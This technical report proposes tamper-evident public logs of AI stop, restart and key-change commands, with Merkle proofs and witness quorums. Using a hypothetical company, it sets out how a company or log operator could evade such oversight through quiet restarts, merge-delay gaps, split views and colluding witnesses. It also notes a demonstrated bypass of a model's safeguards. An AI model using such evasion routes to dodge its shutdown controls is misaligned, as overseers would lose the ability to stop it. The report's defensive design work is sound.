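# Tamper-evident transparency logs for AI stop and restart commands

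## Stop orders, restarts and public logs: the background

A transparency log is a public record whose operator can add entries but cannot secretly alter or remove them. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, a family of logs that list the certificates websites use to prove their identity. The same technique could be used to record every order to stop or restart an AI system, and every change to the cryptographic keys that authorise those orders. Anyone could then see which key authorised each stop, and when. Whether such a log would restrain the people who have the power to stop a system, or catch them if they abuse it, depends a good deal on who those people are.

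### Who can stop an AI system

A hosted model runs on a company's servers and customers reach it over the internet, so the company is the obvious party to stop it. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, a 2026 Scientific American article, Hall quotes Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation on how simple a local stop is: "You literally unplug a cable." Some developers also have a procedure for stopping their systems. At OpenAI, responders who receive an alert about an agent must pause its activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

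A business that deploys AI agents can also stop them. Axios describes a product from MuleSoft, part of Salesforce, that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account. Stops are possible at many other levels, from a single chip to a network connection, and Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) point out in *AI Kill Switches* that someone other than the developer may have technical control at a given level.

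Governments have limited power to stop AI systems. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found binding stop requirements in seven. The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems leave it to the deploying business and the human overseer to stop a running system. The European Commission can make the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it, but no public authority may press the built-in stop button. The US government did bring about a stop in June 2026, when an export-control directive led the developer Anthropic to disable two models for all customers. Stopping a system without the company's cooperation looks harder. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that US officials could not lawfully cut the power to a runaway system fast enough.

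A government normally stops a hosted model by ordering a company to stop it. The company could then quietly undo the stop, and it may want something different from what the government wants.

### A stop on Monday, a restart on Thursday

In a hypothetical example, the head of safety at a company that hosts a model signs a stop command on Monday at 10:00. The command is a short message that names the model, the time and the action (halt, suspend or throttle). The servers check the signature against a list of approved keys and stop answering customers. On Thursday, after engineers have fixed the fault, the head of safety signs a restart command and the servers resume. The person or body allowed to sign these commands is the stop authority, which could also be a regulator or a committee. The list of approved keys has to change occasionally because people leave their jobs or lose their laptops.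 Adding, replacing or revoking a key on the list is a key change.

Real stop orders do not always arrive as signed commands. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the June 2026 directive reached the company as a letter. A log of signed commands can record such an order only if someone first turns the letter into a signed command.

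The log is supposed to expose three abuses, and all of them fit into this one week.

A stop order may be improper. The person who signs on Monday may want to hurt a rival whose product runs on the model, or to shut down a use that embarrasses a minister, and may give "safety" as the reason. Even the simplest stop controls have long been open to misuse. Perez gives the example of the red button beside an escalator, which anyone can press without cause and which can injure riders when pressed. A log entry fixes which key signed the stop and what reason the signer gave, but it cannot establish the motive. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs*, a guide for people who build such systems, notes that "Lies can also be recorded in logs." The entry gives the public a dated claim that someone can dispute.

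The company may also restart the model before Thursday. It might bring the model back on Tuesday night for a few large customers, or for its own research, while the regulator believes it is off. This is called a quiet restart. A company may be tempted to do this because a shutdown hurts its competitive position and disrupts its operations, as Vermeer told Hall. Readers of the log will see the restart if the company signs a restart command and submits it. If the restart is unlogged, somebody has to notice by other means that the model is running.

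The log has to record key changes as well as stop and restart commands. If someone secretly adds a key, its holder can later stop or restart the model with validly signed commands, and a reader who saw only those commands would find them all in order.

A log of stop commands cannot record a failure to issue one. Perez had two language models code 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm and found no stop in 972 of them, so the log would have been blank for those incidents. In 340 of the 972, a stop was available but nobody used it. The incidents come from a database of things that went wrong, so the rate cannot be generalized to all AI systems.

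### Hashes, signatures and append-only records

A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one. For a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. Someone who kept the hash of a stop command can therefore check years later whether the command they are shown is the same one.

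A digital signature needs a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one, so that anyone can check a signature but only someone with the private key can produce a valid one. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this text. It does not show whether that person was the head of safety or a thief, or whether the time written in the message is correct.

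Paper ledgers are roughly append-only because erasures leave marks, but the owner of a computer file can rewrite it without a trace. A transparency log uses hashes and signatures to make such changes detectable. The operator computes a single hash that covers every entry so far, using a structure called a Merkle tree, then signs it along with the number of entries and distributes the result, which is called the tree head. If the operator later changes the recorded date of a stop from Monday to Tuesday, the overall hash changes too. It then no longer matches the tree head that readers received on Monday, which the operator signed.

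*Certificate Transparency*, a 2014 article by Laurie, one of the system's designers at Google, begins with a simpler version in which readers periodically download the whole log and compare copies. A Merkle tree reduces the bandwidth this takes. Both versions depend on outsiders keeping what they received earlier. If nobody kept Monday's tree head, the operator can change Monday's entries without being detected.

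### DigiNotar and Certificate Transparency

Certificate authorities are organisations that sign certificates tying a website's name to its public key. Browsers accept a site on the basis of its certificate. There were several hundred authorities when Laurie wrote, and any of them could sign a certificate for any name. On 28 August 2011 an attacker used a false certificate from one of them, the Dutch firm DigiNotar, to intercept the connections of users in Iran. Later analysis found at least 531 fraudulent certificates and showed that DigiNotar had known of the break-in for more than a month.

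Nobody may ever know how many certificates the attacker created, because DigiNotar itself had no complete record of them. As a result, *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, explains that the only remedy was to remove DigiNotar's root certificate from every browser, which meant browsers stopped trusting its legitimate certificates too. One of the firm's roots served the Dutch government. Laurie reports that for a while people in the Netherlands could not buy or sell cars or clear customs electronically. DigiNotar went bankrupt within a month of the attack.

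Certificate Transparency was the response. Google launched the first log in March 2013, and in 2018 its Chrome browser began to show a full-page warning for sites whose new certificates did not meet its logging policy. *Our Story*, the project's own history, gives these dates and lists problems found through the logs, namely thousands of certificates that the American authority Symantec should not have issued and others that the Chinese authority WoSign had backdated. It also includes an incident from before the first log that closely resembles the secret key change. In 2012 it emerged that the authority Trustwave had given a customer a certificate that could have been used to vouch for nearly any site on the internet.

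Five parties make such a system work. The right-hand column shows who might fill each role in a log of AI stops.

| Role | On the web | In a stop log |
|---|---|---|
| Submitter: sends in entries | Mostly the certificate authorities | The stop authority, or the company that carries out its order |
| Log operator: keeps the log and signs tree heads | Google, Cloudflare, some certificate authorities | Preferably a body with no stake in the stop |
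| Monitor: reads new entries and looks for bad ones | Site owners, researchers, monitoring services | Key holders, regulators, customers, journalists |
| Witness: countersigns tree heads | A later addition, used by several newer logs | The same job, unchanged |
| Client: rejects what is not in the log | The browser | The servers that run the model |

One organisation can fill several roles. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* (2026) describes a certificate authority that submits every certificate it issues to logs and also operates logs. The design allows this because outsiders can check an operator's work without trusting the operator.

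Laurie originally expected browsers and servers to pass tree heads to one another, which he called gossip, to discover whether an operator was showing different logs to different readers. In newer systems, witnesses, which were not in the original plan, do much of that work. As transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains, a witness countersigns a tree head only after checking that the log still contains everything it held the last time the witness signed. It does not check the entries themselves, so it would also countersign a log that contained a fraudulent stop order.

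Monitors judge the log's entries, which takes knowledge that few people have. According to transparency.dev, only the owner of a web domain can tell for certain that a certificate for it is false. In the invented week, the head of safety would recognise a command they never signed, and a customer would notice the model answering on Tuesday, but hardly anyone outside the company could tell that a stated reason was a pretext.

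The comparison with the web is weakest at the client. Laurie calls the scheme a complete solution provided that browsers refuse to connect to sites whose certificates are not in a log. The browser runs on the machine of a user who has good reason to want that check, but the servers that would have to reject an unlogged restart belong to the company that wants the restart.

### Why an internal audit log is not enough

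Many AI systems already keep logs. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically and keep those records for at least six months (Zhang, 2026, *Right to History*). Such records work well for engineers and investigators, but they are weak evidence against the company that keeps them.

Part of the weakness comes from carelessness. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most AI agents write to a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite, and recommends append-only or tamper-evident storage instead. Such storage would protect the record from the agent, but not from the owner of the machine. Zhang built PunkGo, a program that records each action of an AI agent on a personal computer in a log modelled on Certificate Transparency. Zhang acknowledges that although an agent cannot tamper with this log, a person with full administrative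 control of the computer can stop the program, edit the stored data and rebuild the log's whole tree.

In the invented example, the company could rewrite its log by Friday to omit the Tuesday restart, with every hash correct, and give it to the regulator. The forgery can be detected only if someone outside the company has a tree head from before the rewrite.

A company could publish the tree heads and keep the entries private. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) takes a similar approach, anchoring audit trails of agent runs on a blockchain. Anchoring makes later rewriting detectable, but if the entries stay private, the public cannot inspect them as a monitor would. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise calls for tamper-evident records that "authorised parties" can verify. Limiting access is reasonable because an agent's log may be full of its users'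 private data. A stop command contains much less (a model, a time, a key, perhaps a reason), so the case for publishing it is stronger, though publication has drawbacks too.

### No public log of AI stops yet

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public log of AI stop commands operating. The closest projects record the actions of AI agents, which are a different kind of event from a person's order to switch off the whole system. Zhang wrote in February 2026 that nobody had yet applied transparency logs to agents' actions. Several projects have since worked on this, including *Agent Flight Recorder* and *No Decision Without a Record* (2026), which deals with records of the decisions that allow or block an agent's actions.

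None of the forty instruments that Perez surveyed gives a complete account of what someone must preserve after a stop, or of when operation may resume. China's 2026 measures on human-like interactive AI come closest on records. They require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop the service and store the records, but they do not require it to publish them. The directive behind the June 2026 stop remains unpublished. Anthropic announced in a post on X that the government had lifted the directive, and Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) relayed the post.

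The evidence on whether a stop log would work is indirect. Cryptographers have proved what an append-only log guarantees once an entry reaches it. Engineers have built prototypes for AI agents, and researchers have measured how working logs in other fields perform. Some blockchain systems leave a public record each time someone pauses or resumes them, which is probably the closest thing to a stop log in daily use. Behavioural studies bear on whether people act differently when they know a record exists, and real shutdown orders show how much the public learned about them and how soon.

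## Proofs: what an append-only log guarantees and what it does not

A reader who kept Monday's tree head can check on Thursday, without a copy of the log, whether anyone has altered Monday's entries. The check needs a few hundred bytes of data and depends on one assumption about the hash function. It does not detect commands that nobody entered in the log, or a log operator who shows different logs to different people.

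### Seven entries in a tree

Suppose the company from the invented week hosts two models, A and B, and its command log has seven entries by Thursday evening.

| No. | Entry | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop model B | Friday of the week before |
| 2 | Restart model B | Saturday |
| 3 | Stop model A | Monday, 10:00 |
| 4 | Key change: add the deputy's key | Tuesday, 09:00 |
| 5 | Stop model B | Wednesday morning |
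| 6 | Restart model B | Wednesday afternoon |
| 7 | Restart model A | Thursday |

The log operator hashes each entry, which gives H1 to H7. It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, so H1 and H2 give H12, H3 and H4 give H34, and H5 and H6 give H56. H7 has no partner yet, so it moves up a level unchanged. The operator repeats this process until only one hash, the root, remains.

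```
                     root
                 /          \
          H1234                H567
         /     \              /    \
      H12       H34        H56      H7
     /   \     /   \      /   \      |
    H1   H2   H3   H4    H5   H6     |
    |    |    |    |     |    |      |
    1    2    3    4     5    6      7
```

The tree head contains one hash, called the root, and the time of signing. If someone changes a word in entry 3, then H3, H34, H1234 and the root all change.

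Laurie, Messeri and Stradling give the exact rule in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a specification from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards. To hash a list of n entries, the operator splits it so that the left part has k entries, where k is the largest power of two smaller than n. Seven entries split into four and three, and the three into two and one. The shape of the tree depends only on the number of entries, so anyone who knows that number knows where each hash belongs.

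The rule also puts the byte 0x00 in front of every entry and 0x01 in front of every pair of hashes before hashing. Without these bytes, an operator could pass off H3 followed by H4 as a single entry, because it would hash to H34.

### Checking one entry, and checking the whole past

A regulator who wants to know whether the key change is in the log needs its text, its position (entry 4 of 7) and Thursday's tree head. The operator sends an inclusion proof, which here consists of three hashes: H3, H12 and H567. The regulator computes four more:

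1. H4, from the text of the key change
2. H34, from H3 and H4
3. H1234, from H12 and H34
4. the root, from H1234 and H567

If the result equals the root in the tree head, the key change is in the log. The regulator can check this without seeing any of the other six entries. To fake a proof for an entry that is not in the log, the operator would have to find two different inputs with the same hash somewhere along the path.

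A reader who kept Monday's tree head, when the log had three entries, can use a consistency proof to check whether Thursday's seven-entry log still begins with those three. The operator sends four hashes: H3, H4, H12 and H567. The reader first hashes H12 with H3, which must give Monday's root because a tree of three entries has just those two branches. The reader then rebuilds Thursday's root by hashing H3 with H4 to get H34, H12 with H34 to get H1234, and H1234 with H567 to get the root.

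H12 and H3 go into both calculations, so both trees must have the same first three entries. If the operator had changed the date of Monday's stop to Tuesday, H3 would have changed. The old H3 would reproduce only Monday's root, and the new H3 would reproduce only Thursday's.

These proofs grow slowly. Each time the log doubles, the tree gains one level and an inclusion proof gains one hash, so a proof for n entries needs at most log₂(n) hashes, rounded up. At the usual 32 bytes per hash, an inclusion proof for a log with a million entries needs up to 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A consistency proof needs at most one more hash. Zhang measured 14 hashes and 448 bytes at 10,000 entries in PunkGo, which matches the formula.

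The older alternative is a hash chain, in which each new hash covers the new entry and the previous hash. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) compares a chain with a tree on a log of 80 million events. To prove that a randomly chosen event was in the log, the tree needed about 3 KB of data. The chain needed about 800 MB, because the verifier has to go through every event from the chosen one to the latest.

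A log of AI stops would probably never get that large. At a hundred entries a day, it would take 27 years to reach a million. Crosby and Wallach accept that a hash chain is workable when there are few events or when every auditor reads all of them anyway, and a stop log might well meet both conditions. The tree would still be useful because the servers that run the models could check a single restart command without storing the log.

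### The gap between acceptance and publication

An operator signs new tree heads at intervals, and a submitter may not want to wait for the next one. Certificate Transparency therefore lets the operator give the submitter a signed promise, called a signed certificate timestamp, to include the entry later. Both version 1.0 of the protocol (RFC 6962) and version 2.0 (RFC 9162), which formally replaces it, provide for this promise. The operator must add the entry and sign a new root within the log's maximum merge delay, a period it announces before the log opens. Laurie and colleagues deliberately set no upper limit on this period, to leave room for experiments. Browsers can accept the promise in place of a proof, without delaying the connection.

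Suppose the stop log had a maximum merge delay of 24 hours and the servers accepted a promise to publish an entry in place of the published entry. The company signs a restart of model A at 22:00 on Tuesday, receives a promise within seconds and has the model running that night. The operator has until 22:00 on Wednesday to publish the entry. By then the company may have switched the model off again, without anyone having broken a rule. The log would eventually show the restart, but for up to a day everyone who relied on it would have believed that the model was off.

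If the operator never publishes the entry, the promise becomes evidence against the operator, because anyone who holds it can ask for an inclusion proof after the merge delay and the operator cannot supply one. Logs of AI agents can use the same method. In IETF's *The Agent Record* (2026), a draft specification for such logs, the operator issues signed receipts, which can expose a refusal to add an entry but cannot prevent it.

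This works on the web partly because websites send promises to browsers along with certificates and, according to an IETF draft on certificate formats, the rules often require promises from two or more logs. The promise for Tuesday's restart would go only to the company and its servers. A company that wants to hide the restart will not show the promise to anyone, so if the operator then breaks it, no outsider can complain.

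One remedy is for the log to issue no promises, so that clients have to check an inclusion proof instead. The developers of Sigsum, a transparency log project, describe a log design called STFE that works this way. If model A had to check such a proof, it could restart only after the operator had signed a tree head that covers the restart command. The wait can be short, since the reference deployment of *The Agent Record* produces a new tree head every five minutes.

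### Two logs, both with valid proofs

An inclusion proof ties an entry to a tree head, but a dishonest operator can sign more than one tree head. Suppose the operator is helping the company. On Tuesday evening the log has four entries, and the operator then continues it in two versions.

| | What the servers see | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Entries 1 to 4 | As listed above | The same |
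| Entry 5 | Restart model A (Tuesday, 22:00) | Stop model B (Wednesday morning) |
| Latest command for model A | Restart | Stop |

The servers ask for an inclusion proof of the restart and get a valid one, under a tree head with a genuine signature. A journalist who reads the public version on Wednesday sees Monday's stop listed as the last command for model A. Consistency proofs also succeed, because both versions extend the same four entries. This is a split view, and neither the servers nor the journalist can discover it alone. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a misbehaving log can evade their auditing this way. They conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party until other mechanisms, which their specification leaves out, fill the gap.

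The operator does take a lasting risk. The two five-entry tree heads have different roots, and no consistency proof can connect one version to a later state of the other. The operator must therefore keep the two audiences apart permanently, even after Thursday, when model A is officially back. If a single tree head from the servers' version reaches a reader of the public version, that reader has two contradictory statements signed by the operator.

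An operator could also leave the public version frozen at four entries. Readers would then see a correct but outdated log, and an old tree head does not by itself contradict a newer one. The specification therefore requires the operator to answer each request for the latest tree head with one no older than the maximum merge delay. If there are no new entries, the operator must sign the old root again with a fresh timestamp. To hide the restart for longer than that delay, an operator that signed a statement on Tuesday that the log had five entries would have to sign another late on Wednesday that it has four. Here too, someone has to compare the two statements to detect the contradiction.

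### Gossip

The original plan was for readers to make that comparison by gossiping with each other. *Secure Logging Schemes and Certificate Transparency* (Dowling, Günther and colleagues, 2016) describes three ways to do this on the web. A browser can hand the promises it received back to the website on a later visit, so that the site's owner may notice one for a certificate they never requested. Browsers and monitors can leave tree heads on web servers for others to pick up. Or a browser can send everything to an auditor it trusts, who then learns which sites the user visits.

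In *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs*, Chuat, Szalachowski and colleagues (2015) named privacy, efficiency and ease of deployment as the main difficulties with gossip protocols. Five years later, in *Think Global, Act Local*, Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues (2020) judged that the few existing protocols were not suited to near-term deployment.

Privacy would matter less in a stop log, since a tree head does not reveal anybody's browsing. Access looks like the bigger problem. Millions of browsers could encounter the wrong version of a web log, but only the company's own machines see the servers' version of a stop log. The company decides what leaves its network, so gossip cannot expose a split that the company wants to keep secret.

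### How many witnesses have to collude

Witnesses can solve this problem if the servers reject any tree head without outside signatures. The company then has to show its version of the log to outsiders before model A can restart.

Before signing a new tree head, a witness checks a consistency proof from the last tree head it signed to the new one. Once an honest witness has signed the five-entry tree head that includes the restart of model A, it will refuse to sign any tree head from the public version, because no valid consistency proof connects the two.

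A witness's countersignature shows only that nobody has presented a split view to that witness, as a participant on Sigsum's mailing list explained in 2022, so a single witness is not enough to rule out split views. A witness's first signature on a log is even weaker evidence, because the witness has no earlier tree head to compare with. Under *tlog cosignature*, a specification for the format of these signatures, clients can therefore check for a quorum of witnesses before they trust an inclusion proof. Sigsum leaves the exact rule to the client, which might require at least k signatures from a list of ten witnesses, or k signatures including one from a particular witness.

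The number of accomplices that the operator needs follows from simple counting. Let there be n witnesses, let both the servers and the public require k signatures, and let m witnesses collude and sign both versions. Each version then needs another k − m signatures from honest witnesses. No honest witness signs both versions, and there are n − m honest witnesses in total. The split view can succeed only if

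2(k − m) ≤ n − m, which means m ≥ 2k − n.

This is the operator's best case, in which it can choose which version each honest witness sees from the moment of the split. If all the honest witnesses have already signed the public version past that point, only colluders will sign the servers' version, and the operator needs k of them. The numbers for ten witnesses are as follows.

| Signatures required | Colluders needed if the operator can divide the honest witnesses | Colluders needed if all honest witnesses have signed the public version | Absent witnesses that block every new tree head |
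|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 7 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 8 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

If the servers require signatures from five of ten witnesses (k = 5, n = 10), the operator can get two conflicting versions signed without an accomplice by showing one version to half the witnesses and the other to the rest. The rule gives no guarantee unless k is more than half of n. A higher k reduces reliability. If the servers require eight signatures and three witnesses are offline, no new tree head is valid, and a restart that depends on a new tree head has to wait.

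The public also has to check the witnesses' signatures. If the servers require signatures from k of n witnesses and public readers require j, the operator needs k + j − n accomplices among the witnesses to show the two groups different versions of the log. With ten witnesses, if the servers require eight signatures and the public requires none, the result is below zero, so the operator needs no accomplices. All ten witnesses can honestly sign the version in which model A restarts, while the public reads a version that no witness has seen. *The Agent Record* partly remedies this by requiring each witness to publish its signatures where the log operator cannot write. A journalist who looked there would find a root that does not match the public log.

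All of this counts independent witnesses. If ten witnesses run on machines that the company pays for, they should probably count as one.

### What the formal work proves

Crosby and Wallach defined precisely what it means for a log's past to stay fixed, and called the property historical consistency. Suppose a valid consistency proof links two tree heads. If one inclusion proof places event X at position i under the earlier head, and another places event Y at position i under the later head, then X and Y must be the same event.

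The proofs assume that nobody can forge signatures or find hash collisions, that at least one auditor is incorruptible, and that auditors receive tree heads from a variety of sources. They also assume that whoever submits an event follows the protocol honestly at that moment and immediately passes the resulting tree head to auditors. The event then remains safe even if the submitter later turns dishonest and conspires with the operator. This guarantee is strong for Monday's stop command, which the company cannot later erase even with the operator's help. It is less useful for Tuesday's restart, because the company would have to be honest at the moment when it has a reason not to be.

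In Crosby and Wallach's model, a log that nobody audits is not tamper-evident, whatever data structure it uses. They allow auditors to check a random sample, reasoning that an operator who tampers regularly will almost certainly be caught. Sampling seems a poor fit for a stop log, where the abuse might happen only once. A stop log also has so few entries that there is little reason not to check them all.

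Dowling and colleagues analysed Certificate Transparency itself. They set up four games between the log and an attacker and proved that the attacker loses each of them. Three concern a malicious operator, who cannot do any of the following:

- present two different lists of entries for the same tree head
- give a valid inclusion proof for an entry that is absent from the list under the same tree head
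- give a valid consistency proof between two tree heads if the earlier list is not the beginning of the later one

The remaining game protects the operator. A malicious monitor cannot frame an honest operator for breaking a promise that the operator kept. This could matter for a stop log, because a company under suspicion would have a motive to discredit the log that exposed it.

"Cannot" here means that anyone able to rewrite the log unnoticed could also break the hash function. For each game, Dowling and colleagues describe a procedure that turns any successful attack into two different inputs with the same hash, with extra work that grows at most with the square of the number of entries. The framing result also assumes that nobody can forge the operator's signature. The other three results do not need this assumption, and in their games the attacker chooses the log's keys. A thief who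 steals the operator's signing key therefore cannot change the history under a tree head that readers already hold, but could sign a rival tree head and start a split view.

To rule out split views, Dowling and colleagues assume that gossip works as intended and that monitors and auditors eventually share all the tree heads they have seen. Without that assumption, their theorems guarantee only that people with the same tree head have the same log.

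Chase and Meiklejohn (2016), in *Transparency Overlays and Applications*, made the comparison of tree heads part of their definitions. Their overlay is a log server with auditors and monitors that a designer can add to any system whose events should be visible, and they apply it to Certificate Transparency and to Bitcoin. An auditor stores only a short summary of the log, while a monitor stores all of it. They define three guarantees:

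- Consistency: if an auditor believes that an event is in the log and a monitor's copy lacks it, gossip between them produces evidence of the conflict.
- Non-frameability: nobody can produce such evidence against an honest log server.
- Accountability: if the log server promised to include an event and left it out, there is evidence of that too.

The construction needs a signature scheme and a way to commit to a growing list. A collision-resistant hash function is enough for the commitment. For accountability, auditors also have to keep track of promised events they could not find and pass them on to monitors.

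Chase and Meiklejohn then argue step by step that bad events are detected. The system receives a promise for each event. Auditors check that the promised events are in the log, auditors and monitors confirm that they see the same log, and monitors pick out the bad events. If the company restarts model A without submitting anything to the log, the argument fails at its first step. Auditors have no promise to check, the log has no gap, and all the tree heads agree.

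### Unchanged, complete and true

The proofs establish integrity, meaning that nobody can change or remove an entry unnoticed as long as the hash function remains secure and people compare tree heads. None of the three analyses proves that a log is complete (it contains everything that happened) or truthful (its entries are correct), though both properties are easily confused with integrity.

Dowling and colleagues left out threats in which somebody fails to act because, they write, "No theoretical measure can force a CA to log a certificate" (a CA is a certificate authority). On the web, logs depend on an incentive for completeness. Laurie and colleagues expect certificate authorities to submit their certificates because browsers will reject those that are not in a log. A stop log cannot rely on that incentive while the company controls the servers that would reject unlogged commands.

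Zhang argues that PunkGo's log is complete, meaning that every action that passes the program's permission and budget checks leaves an entry, because the program handles actions in a fixed sequence that ends with writing to the log. In a test with 20 actions, the 15 permitted ones produced entries and the 5 forbidden ones did not, as intended. Zhang assumes that the program works correctly and that nobody with full control of the machine interferes with it. The guarantee therefore comes from the software around the log, and it covers only actions that agents submit to that software.

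It also matters who can add entries. Anyone can submit a certificate to a Certificate Transparency log, including a website owner who finds a suspicious one. *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026), a draft for logs that record when a platform suspends or reinstates an AI agent, allows only the log operator to submit entries, and the operator is the platform itself. An outsider who noticed an unlogged restart could not add it to the log.

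Outsiders can at least prove that an entry is absent from a plain log by downloading the whole log. Google, in an overview of verifiable data structures, rates this impractical for an ordinary client, but it is not much of an obstacle for a stop log. A journalist could download every entry and confirm that no restart command for model A was logged before Thursday. If a customer has evidence that the model answered questions on Tuesday night, together these facts point to an unlogged restart.

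The proofs do not show that an entry is true. If Thursday's entry gives "fault repaired" as the reason for the restart, no proof shows whether the engineers repaired the fault. PunkGo has the same limit. Zhang notes that it records what an agent claims to have done and does not check that the output the claim refers to exists. transparency.dev separates checks that the operator is behaving correctly, for which free software libraries can verify inclusion and consistency, from checks that the entries are safe to rely on. It is easy to believe that a log is verified when somebody has done only some of these checks.

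Dates are one kind of statement that outsiders can partly verify. If an entry is absent under Wednesday's tree head and present under Thursday's, the operator added it between the two, whatever date the entry carries. Witnesses' signatures on the tree heads make this hard to dispute. If the company wrote a stop command on Thursday and dated it Monday to appear prompt, anyone with Wednesday's tree head could show that the command was not yet in the log. They could not show whether the company had invented it on Thursday or had signed it on Monday and submitted it late.

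## Protocol design: when a stop, a restart or a key change must be logged

In the invented week, the company could run model A for up to a day before the restart appeared in the public log, because its servers accepted a promise to log the restart instead of waiting for the published entry. Making servers wait for the entry prevents this, but a broken log then delays the command. The main reason to treat stops and restarts differently is that delaying a stop could be dangerous, while delaying a restart is mostly a nuisance.

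### Act then log, or log then act

Under act-then-log, the servers carry out a command after checking its signature, and the company submits it to the log afterwards. Under log-then-act, the servers wait for proof that the command is in the log before carrying it out.

The web's certificate system is moving towards logging before acting. In Certificate Transparency, an authority signs a certificate and then submits it to logs. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned successor in which the authority certifies a website's key by adding it to a log, and the proof of logging becomes part of the certificate.

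The closest formal model of log-then-act comes from Cheval, Moreira and Ryan (2023), in *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)*. They study transparent decryption, a scheme that prevents anyone from decrypting a person's data secretly. Simple programs called trustees hold shares of the decryption key, and any m of the n trustees might suffice to decrypt. Each trustee stores h, the root of the last log it saw. To decrypt something, an investigator logs a request R and sends the trustee R, a newer root h′ and two proofs. The trustee then:

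1. checks the inclusion proof that R is under h′
2. checks the consistency proof that h′ extends h
3. does its part of the decryption and stores h′ in place of h.

Cheval and colleagues used ProVerif, an automated checker for security protocols, to verify that if anyone else learns a secret, its owner will find the request in the log, provided the owner manages to read and verify the log. This holds even if the log operator is malicious, but the trustees must behave correctly.

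Replacing "decrypt" with "restart model A" turns this into a rule for restarts. If the model runs again and a regulator can read the log, the restart command is in it. Cheval and colleagues tell owners who cannot read the log to assume that someone has decrypted their data. A regulator who cannot read the log should likewise assume that the model is running.

A reader can also query a trustee by sending it a random number, which the trustee signs together with its stored root. The reply tells the reader which log the trustee relies on, and the random number rules out an old answer. Servers that answered queries this way would expose a split view, provided the company did not block the query.

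### Three commands, three rules

| Command | Order | When it takes effect | If the log is down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Act, then log | Once the servers have checked the signature | It takes effect anyway, and the company logs it later |
| Restart | Log, then act | Once the servers have checked an inclusion proof and a witnessed tree head | It waits |
| Key change | Log, wait, then act | After a fixed period in public view | The period does not begin |

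Stops are often urgent. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down its model Fable 5 in June 2026. Waiting for an entry to appear in a log with a 24-hour merge delay could have taken far longer. Stopping a model completely is also hard to hide because customers notice at once, so logging the stop an hour later does little harm.

A restart is less urgent than a stop and easier to hide. A model that has been off for three days can usually stay off for another ten minutes, and an operator can easily conceal a restart that serves only a few chosen customers.

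Stopping an AI agent can be unsafe. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites the legal scholar Kolt, who observes that terminating an agent in a high-stakes setting may cause significant economic loss. It also describes a contractual "kill switch" for terminating an agent. A wrongful stop does its harm before anyone has read the log entry. Logging first would not help much, because readers of the log cannot veto the stop. It would also delay justified and unjustified stops by the same few minutes.

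Under act-then-log, the company might never submit the stop to the log. A deadline, such as one hour, would help, as would letting whoever signed the command submit it. The restart rule adds an incentive, because a restart command has to name the stop it lifts and the servers can require that stop to be in the log. A company that never intends to restart the model does not have this incentive.

Key changes are rarely urgent, and someone may use a secretly added key to do harm months later. A waiting period gives the other key holders time to notice and object. An objection only matters if it suspends the change, perhaps until a majority of the other key holders confirm it. The holder of a key that is up for revocation should have no say, because a thief could otherwise block the revocation of a stolen key.

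The wait before a key change takes effect should probably depend on what the change does. Adding a key should always wait. Removing a key's power to restart the model can take effect at once, because a mistake only keeps the model off for longer. Removing a key's power to stop the model should wait, since a company could otherwise revoke the regulator's key just before the regulator needed it, but this means someone who has stolen a stop key can keep stopping the model until the wait is over.

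Weekends matter when choosing the length of the objection period. *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates* (Ristić, 2026) describes a similar problem with web certificates that last seven days. If sites renew them after four days, engineers have three days to fix a failed renewal, but only about one if it fails at a weekend. A 72-hour objection period that starts on Friday evening has the same problem.

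### What an entry contains

An entry needs at least seven fields. The table gives their values for the three commands that concern model A. A separate key controls model B.

| Field | Monday's stop | Tuesday's key change | Thursday's restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command type | Stop (suspend) | Key change (add) | Restart |
| Scope | Model A, all customers | Stops and restarts of model A | Model A, all customers |
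| Issuer | Key K1 | Key K1 | Key K1 |
| Time | Monday, 10:00 | Tuesday, 09:00 | Thursday, 15:00 |
| Sequence number | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Stop being lifted | None | None | Hash of Monday's stop |
| Committed reason | Hash | Hash | Hash |

The signature covers all seven fields. A key change also needs the new public key and the date on which it becomes valid.

**Scope** can be hard to fill in because a company's action may differ from the government's order. Perez explains that the directive barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled its two models for everyone in June 2026 because it could not sort its users by nationality. A log would need separate entries for the government's order and the company's action. Access returned in stages, ending on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the demonstrated way around the model's safeguards. One stop may therefore need several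 restart commands, each lifting part of it.

The **issuer** is a key, and its identifier should not be reused for a new key. The draft by Benjamin and colleagues requires anyone who signs views of a log to set up a new signer with a new identifier when they change keys. Applying the same rule to issuers would keep old stop entries traceable to the key that signed them.

**Time** is only the signer's claim. Successive tree heads show when the entry reached the log.

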